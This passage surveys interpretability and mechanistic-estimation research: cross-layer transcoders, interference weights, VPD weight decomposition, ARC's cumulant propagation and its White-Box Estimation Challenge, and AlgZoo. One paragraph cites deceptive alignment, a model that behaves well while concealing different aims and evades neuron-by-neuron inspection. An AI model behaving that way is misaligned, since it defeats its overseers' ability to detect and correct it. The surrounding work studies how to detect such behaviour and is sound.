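The best-known test of such a chain comes from *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They wanted to follow a language model's computation in units that people can interpret, so they built a "replacement model" in which a trained substitute replaces every MLP block.

Ordinary transcoders, such as those in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), handle one block each. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, which covers all the blocks at once:

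1. Each feature belongs to one layer. It takes a weighted sum of the activations entering that layer's MLP block and outputs zero unless the sum exceeds a threshold.
2. An active feature adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the predicted output of its own layer's MLP block. It adds further vectors to the predictions for all later blocks.
3. The prediction for a block is the sum of what the features in its layer and all earlier layers contribute.

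In symbols, the predicted output of the block in layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)·a(1) + D(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ)

where a(k) lists the feature activations in layer k and D(k→ℓ) holds the vectors they write to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error of all the predictions, plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The attention blocks stay as they are, so the transcoder replaces only part of the network.

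The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its average reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, a version with 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

When the 18-layer model ran with its MLP blocks replaced, its most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. Agreement rose with the number of features and was higher than with a separate transcoder for each layer. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excluded easy cases, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

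Half is still better than adding up the blocks' errors would suggest. If 11.5% is a relative squared error, the sum over the model's 17 MLP blocks is almost 200%, which is worse than predicting zero. But each block in a transformer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it. If the blocks make independent contributions of similar size, the signal and the error grow together, and the total's relative error stays near 11.5%. It rises above that when later blocks respond to errors in their inputs.

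This kind of replacement model doesn't save computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to train, or about 210 hours on one high-end GPU. Gemma 2 2B passes 2,304 numbers between layers, so reading them into 2 million features takes about 4.6 billion weights, more than Gemma itself has.

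Image models seem to tolerate replacement fairly well. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP blocks of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders, without any correction, and generated images from 512 prompts. The images kept the original composition, object placement and style, but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that cross-layer transcoders usually captured 89% to 95% of the variance in an image classifier's MLP outputs. The worst results, about 86%, came from the middle layers.

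Predicting each block accurately doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction of the whole network. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only each block's most active neurons and passed the result through one learned linear map. This method reconstructed the blocks' outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's next-word probabilities closer to the original's. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs evidently doesn't affect the model's predictions.

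### What the error terms hide

Because the replaced model so often disagrees with the original, Ameisen and colleagues mostly study a corrected version that they build separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors (which rescale the activations between blocks) and the true output of every MLP block. They then fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at those values and add an error term to each predicted MLP output so that it equals the true one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the corrected model can match the original's activations exactly on that prompt.

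This match isn't evidence of good prediction, because the error terms come from running the original. A transcoder that always output zero would match just as well, because the error terms would supply everything. We therefore need to know how much of the answer comes from the features. Ameisen and colleagues trace the influences on the output backwards and calculate what share starts at the words of the prompt rather than at an error term. On one prompt, which ended "Examiner interviews are available via", the share was 61% for the cross-layer transcoder and 37% for separate transcoders.

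The errors can hide how a network handles unusual inputs, where a safety check would most need an explanation. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request whose letters had been scrambled. Almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. They point out that the transcoder was likely to do badly on such unusual text.

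The corrected model also responds differently from the original when its activations are changed. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4, and the difference grew considerably over the following layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar mismatch in the separate transcoders for Gemma 3 4B. They compared how a small change in each input affects the outputs of an MLP block and those of its transcoder. In one late layer, the two sets of responses had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that copied individual neurons of the original MLP, and the remaining features reached only about 0.05. A transcoder can therefore be accurate on the true input and still respond wrongly to small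 errors in it, such as those passed on by earlier transcoders in a chain.

### Connections that never matter

The strength of the direct connection between two features is the product of the vector that one writes and the weights with which the other reads. In principle, one could list all such connections without running the network, and the list would describe how the components work together on every input.

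Many of the connections are misleading. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. One of its tasks was to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE after the token "IN", where the right answer is "E". The strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model outweigh this connection, and the little effect it has makes the model's predictions worse.

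Such interference weights arise because the model has to represent 4,096 tokens, along with everything else, in vectors of only 256 numbers. It can't set each connection separately, so strengthening a useful one also changes others.

Turner and colleagues wrote out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million, and used 537 million tokens of text to estimate how much each one affects the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But in a random sample, nearly half of the connections helped at least slightly on average. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would take about 2.4% of the connections. Keeping 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million connections for a model with 2.9 million parameters.

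Even connections with a real effect can mislead when read separately. One feature responded to line breaks in blocks of code, yet its largest positive connections came from token positions. Position also reached the feature through the attention block, with the opposite sign, and the two inputs summed to a nearly constant amount. Someone who looked at only one input would wrongly conclude that position mattered a great deal.

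Turner and colleagues suspect that better features would allow a shorter list. Finding which connections matter still took a large amount of text and many runs of the model, so the weights alone were not enough.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Braun and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire avoid substitutes. Their method, VPD, expresses each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder. Each piece responds to a single direction in the input and writes a single direction to the output.

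A second network learns to predict which pieces matter for each token. Training rewards it for choosing as few as possible, and also checks that the other pieces are unnecessary. The model must give the same answer when any combination of those other pieces is removed, fully or partly, and not just when all of them are removed together. This includes combinations that an algorithm picks to do the most damage.

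This condition keeps VPD from producing a useless lookup table, with one piece for each training example that gives the right output on that example and is switched off on all others. Such a solution would reproduce the training data perfectly, but it would fail the test because switching on some of the supposedly irrelevant pieces would ruin the output. The condition is also meant to let explanations be combined. If one set of pieces accounts for the first input and another set for the second, the model should still handle both inputs when it uses the two sets together.

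In the four-layer model, about 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. When the model ran with only the pieces that had any predicted importance, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

VPD was much less sensitive than the transcoders to where its inputs came from. With VPD, the loss rose by about 0.32 to 0.42 whether the blocks received true activations or the outputs of earlier replacements. Transcoders did better under the conditions they were trained for, but far worse under others. VPD's stability makes sense because its pieces are parts of the original matrices and feed into the original activation functions, so they should respond to a slightly wrong input much as the original network would.

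But VPD doesn't predict the network's output in advance. The network that chooses the pieces needs the activations from every layer of the original network, so you have to run the original first. Braun and colleagues also point out that their diagrams of how pieces influence each other don't contain enough information to calculate an output.

### Parts that can't coordinate

A more basic objection to the whole approach is that understanding every part of a network may not amount to understanding the network, because its behaviour comes from how the parts interact. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer of ARC illustrates this with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while concealing different aims. A single neuron can't be deceptive, so someone who checked each neuron separately would find no deception even in a deceptive model.

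The error formulas show how this could happen with predictions. Suppose 32 components each deviate from their descriptions by about 6% of the signal. Each description has a relative squared error of 0.39%, which looks excellent. Together, the deviations add up to about 35% of the signal if they are independent, but 200% if they all point in the same direction, which is enough to reverse the output. Testing the components one at a time would not distinguish the two cases.

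Winer accepts the objection to simple pieces but thinks a better decomposition can meet it. Each piece must be simple enough to be harmless by itself, and the pieces must be unable to work together towards a bad outcome. To ensure this, Winer suggests requiring the pieces to be independent. Neurons fail this requirement because, although each one does something simple with the activations it receives, its behaviour is correlated with that of other neurons and with its own behaviour on other inputs.

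VPD's search looks for the most damaging combination of supposedly irrelevant pieces to remove. After 20 steps, the model's word probabilities diverged from the original's by 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 320 steps the divergence was 40, and the output was completely different. So pieces that look irrelevant separately can still have a large joint effect. Braun and colleagues expect that much more resistance to such a search is possible, but they don't think complete resistance is necessary or even desirable, since the worst combinations may never come up in practice.

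A chain of learned predictors doesn't meet ARC's standard either, because every predictor trained on examples relies on patterns in those examples holding for other inputs. ARC's rule against trusting samples forbids this for components as well as for whole networks. For example, if a neuron in layer 6 and a neuron in layer 8 rise and fall together on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimator can't rely on them doing so on other inputs.

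Because training makes a network's components work together, ARC's estimators don't require the components to be independent. They build the estimate from terms that an observer with limited computing power would have no reason to think are correlated. If the terms turn out to be correlated, ARC expects there to be a structural reason, which someone can supply to the estimator as advice. Winer acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet have a non-trivial example of this last step that it fully understands.

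## Predicting average behaviour from the weights alone

A chain of predictors can predict the network's average output over all the inputs it might receive by passing whole distributions from layer to layer. ARC's method for this, cumulant propagation, needs only the weights and a formula for the input distribution.

### The small network's average

Suppose both inputs of the small network, y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), come independently from a standard normal distribution. Its average output takes three steps to work out:

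1. The pre-activations x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are both normal, with mean 0 and variance 1 + 1 = 2.
2. The ReLU of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ averages σ/√(2π). With σ = √2 this is 1/√π, or 0.564.
3. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so y averages 2 × 0.564 − 0.564 = 0.564.

This answer is exact and takes only a few operations. Monte Carlo sampling needs about 34,000 runs to reach a standard error of 0.01, because the variance of y is 5 × (1 − 1/π), or about 3.41, and the standard error after N runs is √(3.41/N).

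The calculation is exact because the pre-activations are exactly normal, which is generally true only in the first layer. If we pass y through another ReLU and treat y as normal with mean 0.564 and variance 3.41, we estimate an average output of 1.05. The true average is 0.913, so the estimate is 15% too high.

Average behaviour is easier to predict in wide networks, because a pre-activation in a later layer is a weighted sum of many neurons' outputs, and such sums tend to be close to normal by the central limit theorem. Cumulant propagation starts from this normal approximation and tracks the most important departures from it.

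### Cumulants

Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution at increasing levels of detail. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided the distribution is, for one neuron or for several jointly. In a normal distribution, every cumulant from the third order up is zero.

The definition comes from average products of the variables. Writing κ for a cumulant and E for an average,

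E[XᵢXⱼ] = κᵢⱼ + κᵢκⱼ

E[XᵢXⱼXₖ] = κᵢⱼₖ + κᵢⱼκₖ + κᵢₖκⱼ + κⱼₖκᵢ + κᵢκⱼκₖ

and so on, with one term for each way of dividing the variables into groups.

Adding independent variables shrinks the higher cumulants relative to the variance. The ReLU of a normal variable with mean 0 has a skewness (the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation) of 1.64, but the sum of 256 such variables has a skewness of 0.10. Cumulant propagation therefore keeps the cumulants up to some order K and mostly ignores the rest. With K = 2, it treats every layer's pre-activations as jointly normal.

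### From layer to layer

Matrix multiplication is the easy step, because the cumulants of weighted sums are weighted sums of cumulants. If μ holds the means and Σ the covariances, multiplying by W turns them into Wμ and WΣWᵀ. Third-order cumulants need three copies of the matrix:

κ′(a,b,c) = Σ W(a,i)·W(b,j)·W(c,k)·κ(i,j,k), summed over all i, j and k

This is exact but expensive. An n-neuron layer has about n³ third-order cumulants, and updating them takes on the order of n⁴ operations.

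Activation functions are harder, and for these Wu and colleagues use Hermite expansions. A Hermite expansion rewrites a function as a sum of polynomials chosen to be uncorrelated with each other when the input is normal. For a pre-activation z with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let t = (z − μ)/σ. Then

ReLU(z) = h₀ + h₁σ·t + (h₂σ²/2)·(t² − 1) + (h₃σ³/6)·(t³ − 3t) + …

Here h₀ is the average of ReLU(z), h₁ is the probability that the neuron is active, and h₂ is the probability density of z at zero. For the neurons in the small network, the terms up to t² add up to

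ReLU(z) ≈ 0.282 + 0.5z + 0.141z²

which gives 3.05 at z = 3 and −0.08 at z = −1, compared with true values of 3 and 0.

Expanding two neurons' outputs in this way gives a formula for their covariance. If their pre-activations are jointly normal with covariance C, then

Cov[ReLU(zᵢ), ReLU(zⱼ)] = h₁(i)h₁(j)·C + h₂(i)h₂(j)·C²/2 + h₃(i)h₃(j)·C³/6 + …

When the higher cumulants aren't zero, the formula gains extra terms that contain them.

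In a wide random network, the covariance C between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, or 0.06 at width 256. If both neurons have mean 0 and variance 1, the first term is about 0.016 and the second about 0.0003, so the first is enough. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. With C = 1, the first term is 0.25, while the true variance of the output is 0.341. Using the first term alone would therefore underestimate every neuron's variance by 27% at any width.

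Higher cumulants have the same problem whenever one neuron appears in them more than once. Wu and colleagues solve it by expanding powers of the activation function as well. For K = 2, they calculate each variance from the average of ReLU(z)², which has an exact formula. When K is odd, they also track one total from the next order up. For example, when K = 1, they track the sum of the variances, because the average output of a ReLU depends on its input's variance. When they removed these two adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

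### The algorithm for means and covariances

The K = 2 version is short enough to write out. Start with all means at 0, all variances at 1 and all covariances at 0, then do the following for each weight matrix W:

1. Replace μ with Wμ and Σ with WΣWᵀ.
2. If W is the last matrix, stop. The answer is μ.
3. For each neuron, take its mean μ and standard deviation σ, let t = μ/σ, and calculate
   - a = μ·Φ(t) + σ·φ(t), the average of its ReLU
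   - b = (μ² + σ²)·Φ(t) + μσ·φ(t), the average of the square of its ReLU
   - c = Φ(t), the probability that it is active
4. Replace the neuron's mean with a and its variance with b − a². Multiply the covariance of each pair of neurons by both their values of c.

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and φ(t) is its density at t.

On the small network, the first step gives both neurons a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, with no covariance between them. The third step gives a = 0.564, b = 1 and c = 0.5. The last matrix then maps the two means of 0.564 to 0.564, which is correct. Cumulant propagation is always exact for networks with one hidden layer.

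The algorithm takes about 7n³ FLOPs per hidden layer. For four hidden layers of 256 neurons, that is roughly 470 million FLOPs, about the same as 700 forward passes. It therefore improves on sampling only if its estimate is more accurate than an average of 700 runs.

### What Wu and colleagues proved

For a random network of fixed depth, propagating cumulants up to order K leaves a mean squared error of about 1/n^K. Sampling needs about n^K runs to match that error, and each run takes about n² operations.

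Updating the cumulants of order K takes about n^(K+1) operations when they are stored as a full table. Wu and colleagues found a factorised form for cumulants of order three and above that holds the same information in a table smaller by a factor of n, so updating them takes only about n^K operations.

The main theorem covers every target error ε² of order 1/n² or smaller, as long as ε shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. The factorised algorithm reaches the target in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the algorithm is faster by a factor of the width n. The speedup can be larger when the target is close to 1/n^K for a whole number K, but for targets in between, the algorithm has to go up to the next order and do more work than the target requires.

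The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues expect that the proof can be extended. It also omits constants that grow with depth. The researchers conjecture that for a network with L hidden layers, the error as a share of the output's variance is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. With sampling, this relative error doesn't depend on depth.

These results concern the average output of a single network over inputs. Much of the theory of wide random networks instead fixes the input and averages over random weights, so it is little help in predicting how a given network differs from the rest.

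### Tests against sampling

Wu and colleagues tested the method on random ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, running each network about 17 billion times to measure the true average. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorised versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient, and sometimes more. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The method also did poorly on narrow networks, where a higher K could increase the error.

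Cumulant propagation has a larger advantage over sampling when events are rare. Suppose an output exceeds some threshold with probability p, and we estimate p from N runs. The expected squared error is about p/N. Guessing zero has a squared error of p², so it is more accurate than sampling when p is below 1/N.

To test this, Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a step function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs, third-order propagation had a relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/5,695. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than that. One alternative measured the mean and variance by sampling and assumed a normal distribution. Most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants, which strongly affect the tails.

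These comparisons count FLOPs. In running time on a GPU, cumulant propagation still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but it generally did worse than its FLOP count suggests. ARC says it often loses to sampling. The program spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which run inefficiently in Python, so a better implementation could probably close much of the gap.

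Because the estimates are differentiable, they can also guide training. Wu and colleagues trained a random network of width 8 to imitate one of width 16 by reducing the estimated average difference between their outputs. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples. One possible reason is that sampling errors are independent from step to step, so they tend to cancel, while the estimator's bias doesn't.

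### Mechanistic estimates and the matching sampling principle

The distinction between mechanistic estimates and sampling isn't always clear. For activation functions such as GELU, Wu and colleagues' program calculates one-dimensional averages by evaluating the function at 100 chosen points. They concede that this step is arguably not mechanistic, although it doesn't run the network.

ARC's wider goal is the matching sampling principle, which applies Wu and colleagues' conjecture about mechanistic procedures to sampling. Under this principle, some mechanistic method should be at least as accurate as sampling when given the same amount of computation, plus suitable advice if the network is trained. The intuition is that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking at random. ARC compares its result for random networks to part of the base case in a proof by induction,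 and each step of training to a later step of the proof.

Even for random networks, the base case, nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when the number of layers grows without limit, or when the width is fixed and the required accuracy keeps rising.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In June 2026, ARC opened a public contest to write programs that receive the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate its average outputs (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The contest began with networks that had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, but Phase 1 used 32 layers.

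AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest with ARC, allowed any method, including sampling. Programs had a fixed budget of FLOPs for each network, which in Phase 1 was enough for about 65,000 forward passes. The score was the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used. This share had a minimum value, which stopped inaccurate programs from winning by using very little compute. Above that minimum, plain sampling gets the same score however much of the budget it uses, because halving the number of runs doubles the mean squared error.

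Participants catalogued entrants' published methods in *A technique census of Phase 1*, which a contestant with the forum name jamesrahenry updated in August 2026. The table combines figures from both. The last column is the number of plain sampling runs that would give the same error, based on a typical output variance of 0.0405.

| Method in Phase 1 | Mean squared error | Equivalent runs |
|---|---|---|
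| Propagated means, with true variances supplied | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 570 |
| Best documented new propagation method | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 15,000 |
| Normal approximation, with true means and covariances supplied at every layer | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 |
| Plain sampling with the full budget | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 63,000 |
| Most accurate documented sampling method | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 260,000 |
| Leading entry (method unpublished) | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 million |

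In the first census, methods that summarise the last layer by its means and variances had an error floor of about 9 × 10⁻⁷, regardless of budget. Even supplying the true moments barely lowers the error below this floor, so the limit comes from the normal approximation. In practice, propagation has a much larger error because it has to estimate those moments through 32 layers.

The comparison with sampling also depends on how much compute each method uses. Covariance propagation takes about as much compute as 512 forward passes at this width, and jamesrahenry found the two methods about equally accurate when given that amount. But sampling can use the other 64,000 runs to reduce its error, while covariance propagation can use more compute only by tracking higher cumulants, which improved accuracy little at this depth.

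### How the samplers improved

The best documented sampling methods sample only the direction of the input. Doubling the input of these networks doubles the output, so the average over input length has an exact formula. Several teams used the same 66,048 directions, which point both ways along each axis in 129 sets of 256 perpendicular axes. Each axis makes the same angle with every axis in the other sets.

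The contestant kaileh57 proved that this arrangement is nearly the best possible for very wide random networks. No other set of that many directions could reduce the expected error by more than about 0.02%, unless it gave some directions negative weights or was chosen for the particular network.

Some entries also used the weights to reduce computation. A rough propagation of means and variances identifies neurons that are almost always off, which a program can skip, and neurons that are almost always on, which it can treat as linear. The program can then concentrate its computation on the remaining neurons.

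Others used propagation to correct the sample. Team Puffi propagated cumulants through the first nine layers, where they are still fairly accurate, and compared the result with the sample's average at the ninth layer. The team used the difference, which shows how unrepresentative the sample is, to estimate the error in the final output. The correction reduced the mean squared error by 17.6%.

These hybrids run the network many thousands of times, so they aren't mechanistic in ARC's sense. It is less clear whether the leading entry is mechanistic, because the contestant who submitted it, ednacob, had not explained it when Phase 1 closed. Its error is about a fifth of what the standard set of directions achieves, at about half the budget. Two entries with even better scores disappeared from the leaderboard in the final rescoring.

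### Why depth hurts

Depth matters partly because errors in the propagated means persist. The contestant hyojun_kwon found that each layer passes on such an error at about its original size, so the errors from all 32 layers accumulate. The neurons also become more closely linked in the later layers, where groups of them cross zero together, which is hard to describe with a normal distribution.

Higher cumulants help less as the network gets deeper. According to the first census, ARC's third-order program reduced the error 46-fold at a depth of 4 but only 1.3-fold at a depth of 32, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory. The growth in error roughly fits the conjecture of Wu and colleagues, which implies that third-order error rises with the cube of the depth and fourth-order error with the fourth power. Team Puffi measured exponents of 2.69 and 4.13.

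The higher cumulants contain useful information. When a participant supplied the true third cumulants at the last layer, the error fell about tenfold. But the higher cumulants are hard to estimate accurately after so many layers.

Correcting the chain one piece at a time is also hard, because its errors partly cancel. When the contestant trim_qewas replaced the propagated variances in a tuned estimator with the true ones, the final error became 8.5 times worse. By contrast, multiplying the result of covariance propagation by 0.992 cut its error to about a third, which matched full third-order propagation with 1/500 of the compute. Three teams arrived at nearly the same factor, but nobody has derived it.

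Team Puffi had more success by changing how they stored the higher cumulants. Their propagation method uses an idea from cosmology to rebuild the fourth-order cumulants at each layer from at most four patterns in the covariances. It had about half the error of full fourth-order propagation with roughly 1/200 of the computation, but still eight times the error of well-chosen sampling on the same networks.

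Unlike depth, width favours covariance propagation over sampling. jamesrahenry compared the two methods with equal compute across five widths and seven depths. Sampling overtook propagation somewhere below 24 layers at width 64, at around 32 layers at width 256, and at 48 or more at width 1,024. The two methods were therefore almost exactly equal on the Phase 1 networks. With trained corrections, propagation would stay ahead to greater depths.

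### Phase 2

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* explains that the organisers changed the networks to make cumulant propagation more competitive, because variations on sampling had tended to do best. The new networks were 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. The budget again covered about 65,000 forward passes.

The change divides L/n by eight. If the conjectured formula is right, the limit on the error falls by a factor of 64 for covariance propagation and 512 for third-order propagation.

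The results on the public leaderboard were very different from those in Phase 1. *Everything we tried*, a September 2026 post by 504aldo, a one-person team ranked about tenth, reported an error of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ using a quarter of the budget, about 200 times better than sampling with the same computation. Even ARC's basic covariance program, which used only 2.4% of the budget, had about a thirteenth of the error of sampling with the same computation.

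The original third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget. To fit within the budget, 504aldo treated the third cumulants as a sum of contributions, one from each ReLU layer, and carried each contribution through the later layers. Older contributions are concentrated in fewer directions, so the program compresses them after four layers and again after seven. Dropping the older contributions and keeping only the four or five most recent raised the error at least sixfold.

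Another improvement came from the fourth cumulants. 504aldo found that their most important part was close to a multiple of the covariance matrix, with a different multiple for each layer. Using this pattern halved the error with almost no extra computation. The 16 multiples were fitted to eight example networks, and nobody has explained why the pattern holds.

Fitted numbers like these make a method less purely mechanistic. The organisers also award a prize for the method that most improves their understanding. Under the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, entries count for less if they depend heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants. 504aldo's tuning seems fairly harmless, since changing all the multiples by 10% changed the error by about 2% at most.

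Sampling was still useful for estimates that used little compute. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) averaged two estimates, giving 75% of the weight to covariance propagation and 25% to a small sample. This lowered the score by about 25% from the baseline while using 9% of the budget. The two methods make different kinds of error, so their average can be more accurate than either. 504aldo found no such benefit from adding samples to the more accurate third-order method, because nothing that could be measured with little compute was closely related to its remaining error.

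The leader on 10 September had an error of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ and used 16% of the budget, both better than 504aldo's results. 504aldo couldn't work out how, and suspected that the leading entries represented the cumulants in an entirely different way. Submissions closed on 17 October, and a contestant's post gives 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. The September standings are provisional because the final ranking depends on networks that the contestants have never seen.

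## Learned descriptions of the weights of trained networks

ARC's estimators work on random networks because no hidden pattern links the weights to each other. Training creates such patterns because it changes all the weights together to produce a particular behaviour. ARC therefore expects its current methods to fail on trained networks, where a few specific higher-order departures from a normal distribution can matter much more than the low-order ones that cumulant propagation tracks.

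The proposed remedy is to give the estimator advice, meaning extra information about which departures to track. The advice could be a structured procedure for drawing weights at random, chosen so that the network's actual weights look like a typical draw. The usual methods could then handle the remaining randomness.

### One strong direction

Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, and each weight starts as an independent normal random number with variance 1/1,000. Training then adds the same list of numbers, v, to every neuron's weights, where each entry of v is 0.032 or −0.032, about the typical size of the original weights. A neuron in the next layer averages the 1,000 ReLU outputs to get y. If the inputs are standard normal, how often does y exceed 2?

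We would predict from the mean and variance of the weights alone that it never does. If the weights were independent, the 1,000 outputs would be nearly independent too, and y would stay within about 0.1 of 0.564 on practically every input.

Covariance propagation does better because it uses the actual weights, which show that the neurons rise and fall together. It gets the average of y right and estimates a standard deviation of 0.50. But it assumes y is normally distributed, which implies that y exceeds 2 on 0.2% of inputs and is negative on 13%, even though an average of ReLU outputs can't be negative.

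The structured recipe is "independent normal weights, plus v for every neuron". It leads to a better answer:

1. Each neuron's pre-activation is its own random sum plus a shared number t = v·x, which is standard normal.
2. For a fixed t, the random sums are nearly independent, so averaging 1,000 outputs removes almost all the variation. What remains is y ≈ t·Φ(t) + φ(t), with Φ and φ as in the previous section.
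3. This formula gives 0.01 at t = −2, 0.40 at t = 0 and 2.01 at t = 2, so y exceeds 2 when t is above about 1.99.
4. A standard normal variable is that large 2.3% of the time.

The true frequency is more than ten times the covariance propagation estimate. A wider layer wouldn't help, because every neuron shares t, so y never becomes normal. The recipe describes the pattern in a million weights with only 1,000 numbers.

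Finding v is easy here because it is by far the strongest channel in the matrix's singular value decomposition. A related problem is to estimate how often a random input has a nonnegative product with all k randomly drawn vectors. ARC believes it has solved this problem for the case with one special direction, apart from some details. It has no general solution when the vectors vary unequally in many directions, or when training has selected them.

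### Writing the advice during training

ARC wants an algorithm that updates the advice at every training step. A natural starting point is to record each change to the weights. When plain gradient descent processes one example, it changes each neuron's weights by some multiple of the layer's input, so the change is a single direction, like v, with a different strength for each neuron. For the 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, each change takes about 2,000 numbers to record, so after 1,000 examples a list of the changes would be twice the size of the matrix. The algorithm has to merge the changes into something shorter, and nobody knows yet how to do this in general.

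ARC limits the advice to about the length of the network's weights, and limits the computation for producing it to about as much as training took. At worst, producing the advice would roughly double the computation needed for training.

Under a further rule, the network's input has two parts, a context and the rest, and the estimator must predict the average output for a randomly chosen context. This prevents the advice from simply containing the answer, because with enough possible contexts the advice is too short to list all the answers.

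Advice is also meant to leave out facts that are true by luck. Suppose a network reads 100 bits but only the first ten affect its output, and it happens to output 1 for 49% of the 1,024 possible combinations of those ten. The advice should include the fact that only ten bits matter, but not the 49%. The estimator can try the combinations itself, and if it has time for only 512 of them, it assumes that the rest split evenly. Its squared error is then about a quarter of that from 512 random samples. This modest gain shows why ARC in general promises only to match sampling.

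The shortest description of a network isn't necessarily the most useful. The program AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce every weight. But doing so means repeating the training. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run.

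The relevant measure may be sophistication, which counts only the structured part of a description. A string of random bits has no short description, but its sophistication is low because calling it random describes everything important about it. In the example above, v is the structure, and the million normal numbers are the random remainder.

ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the output weights. For the worst choices of those weights, the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones, so cumulant propagation can fail. ARC instead writes the output as a polynomial in the inputs and gives the estimator tables of the coefficients as advice. ARC believes an algorithm could learn these tables alongside gradient descent. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from the tables. Brute force is fast enough if the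 hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, but ARC was still looking for a method that works at more moderate widths.

In mid-November 2026, the newest research post listed on the Alignment Research Center's website was Winer's overview, which reports no general method for trained networks.

### AlgZoo

*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights each. The networks ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and have to give the position of the second largest. For ARC, explaining one of these networks means deriving a good estimate of its accuracy from its weights. So far the analysis has been done by hand, without learned advice.

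| Weights | Neurons | Numbers in the list | Measured accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | About 99.99% | Almost exact, with a handful of operations |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

The smallest network resembles one that ARC built by hand. In the handmade version, the two neurons compute ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so whichever is positive shows which number is smaller, and therefore second largest. The trained version subtracts slightly different multiples of x₁ and x₂, and the multiples depend on which of six regions the input falls in. The answer is right in four of the regions even though the multiples differ. The other two require equal multiples, and there the multiples match to about one part in 2¹¹. The network therefore errs only when the two numbers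 are almost the same, which happens about once in every 2π × 2¹¹ (roughly 13,000) inputs. This agrees closely with the measured error rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

Checking every region doesn't scale because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

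In the 432-weight network, ARC worked out what five of the 16 neurons do. One holds approximately the largest positive number so far, excluding the most recent number. Others hold similar maximums but exclude a different number. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But the trained network's other 11 neurons are mostly more densely connected, and the errors in the approximate descriptions grow as the neurons get more complicated. So ARC understands part of the mechanism but still can't use it to calculate the trained network's accuracy of 95.3%.

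ARC has challenged other researchers to match sampling on this network. A single estimate could be right by luck, so a method's score is its average squared error over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

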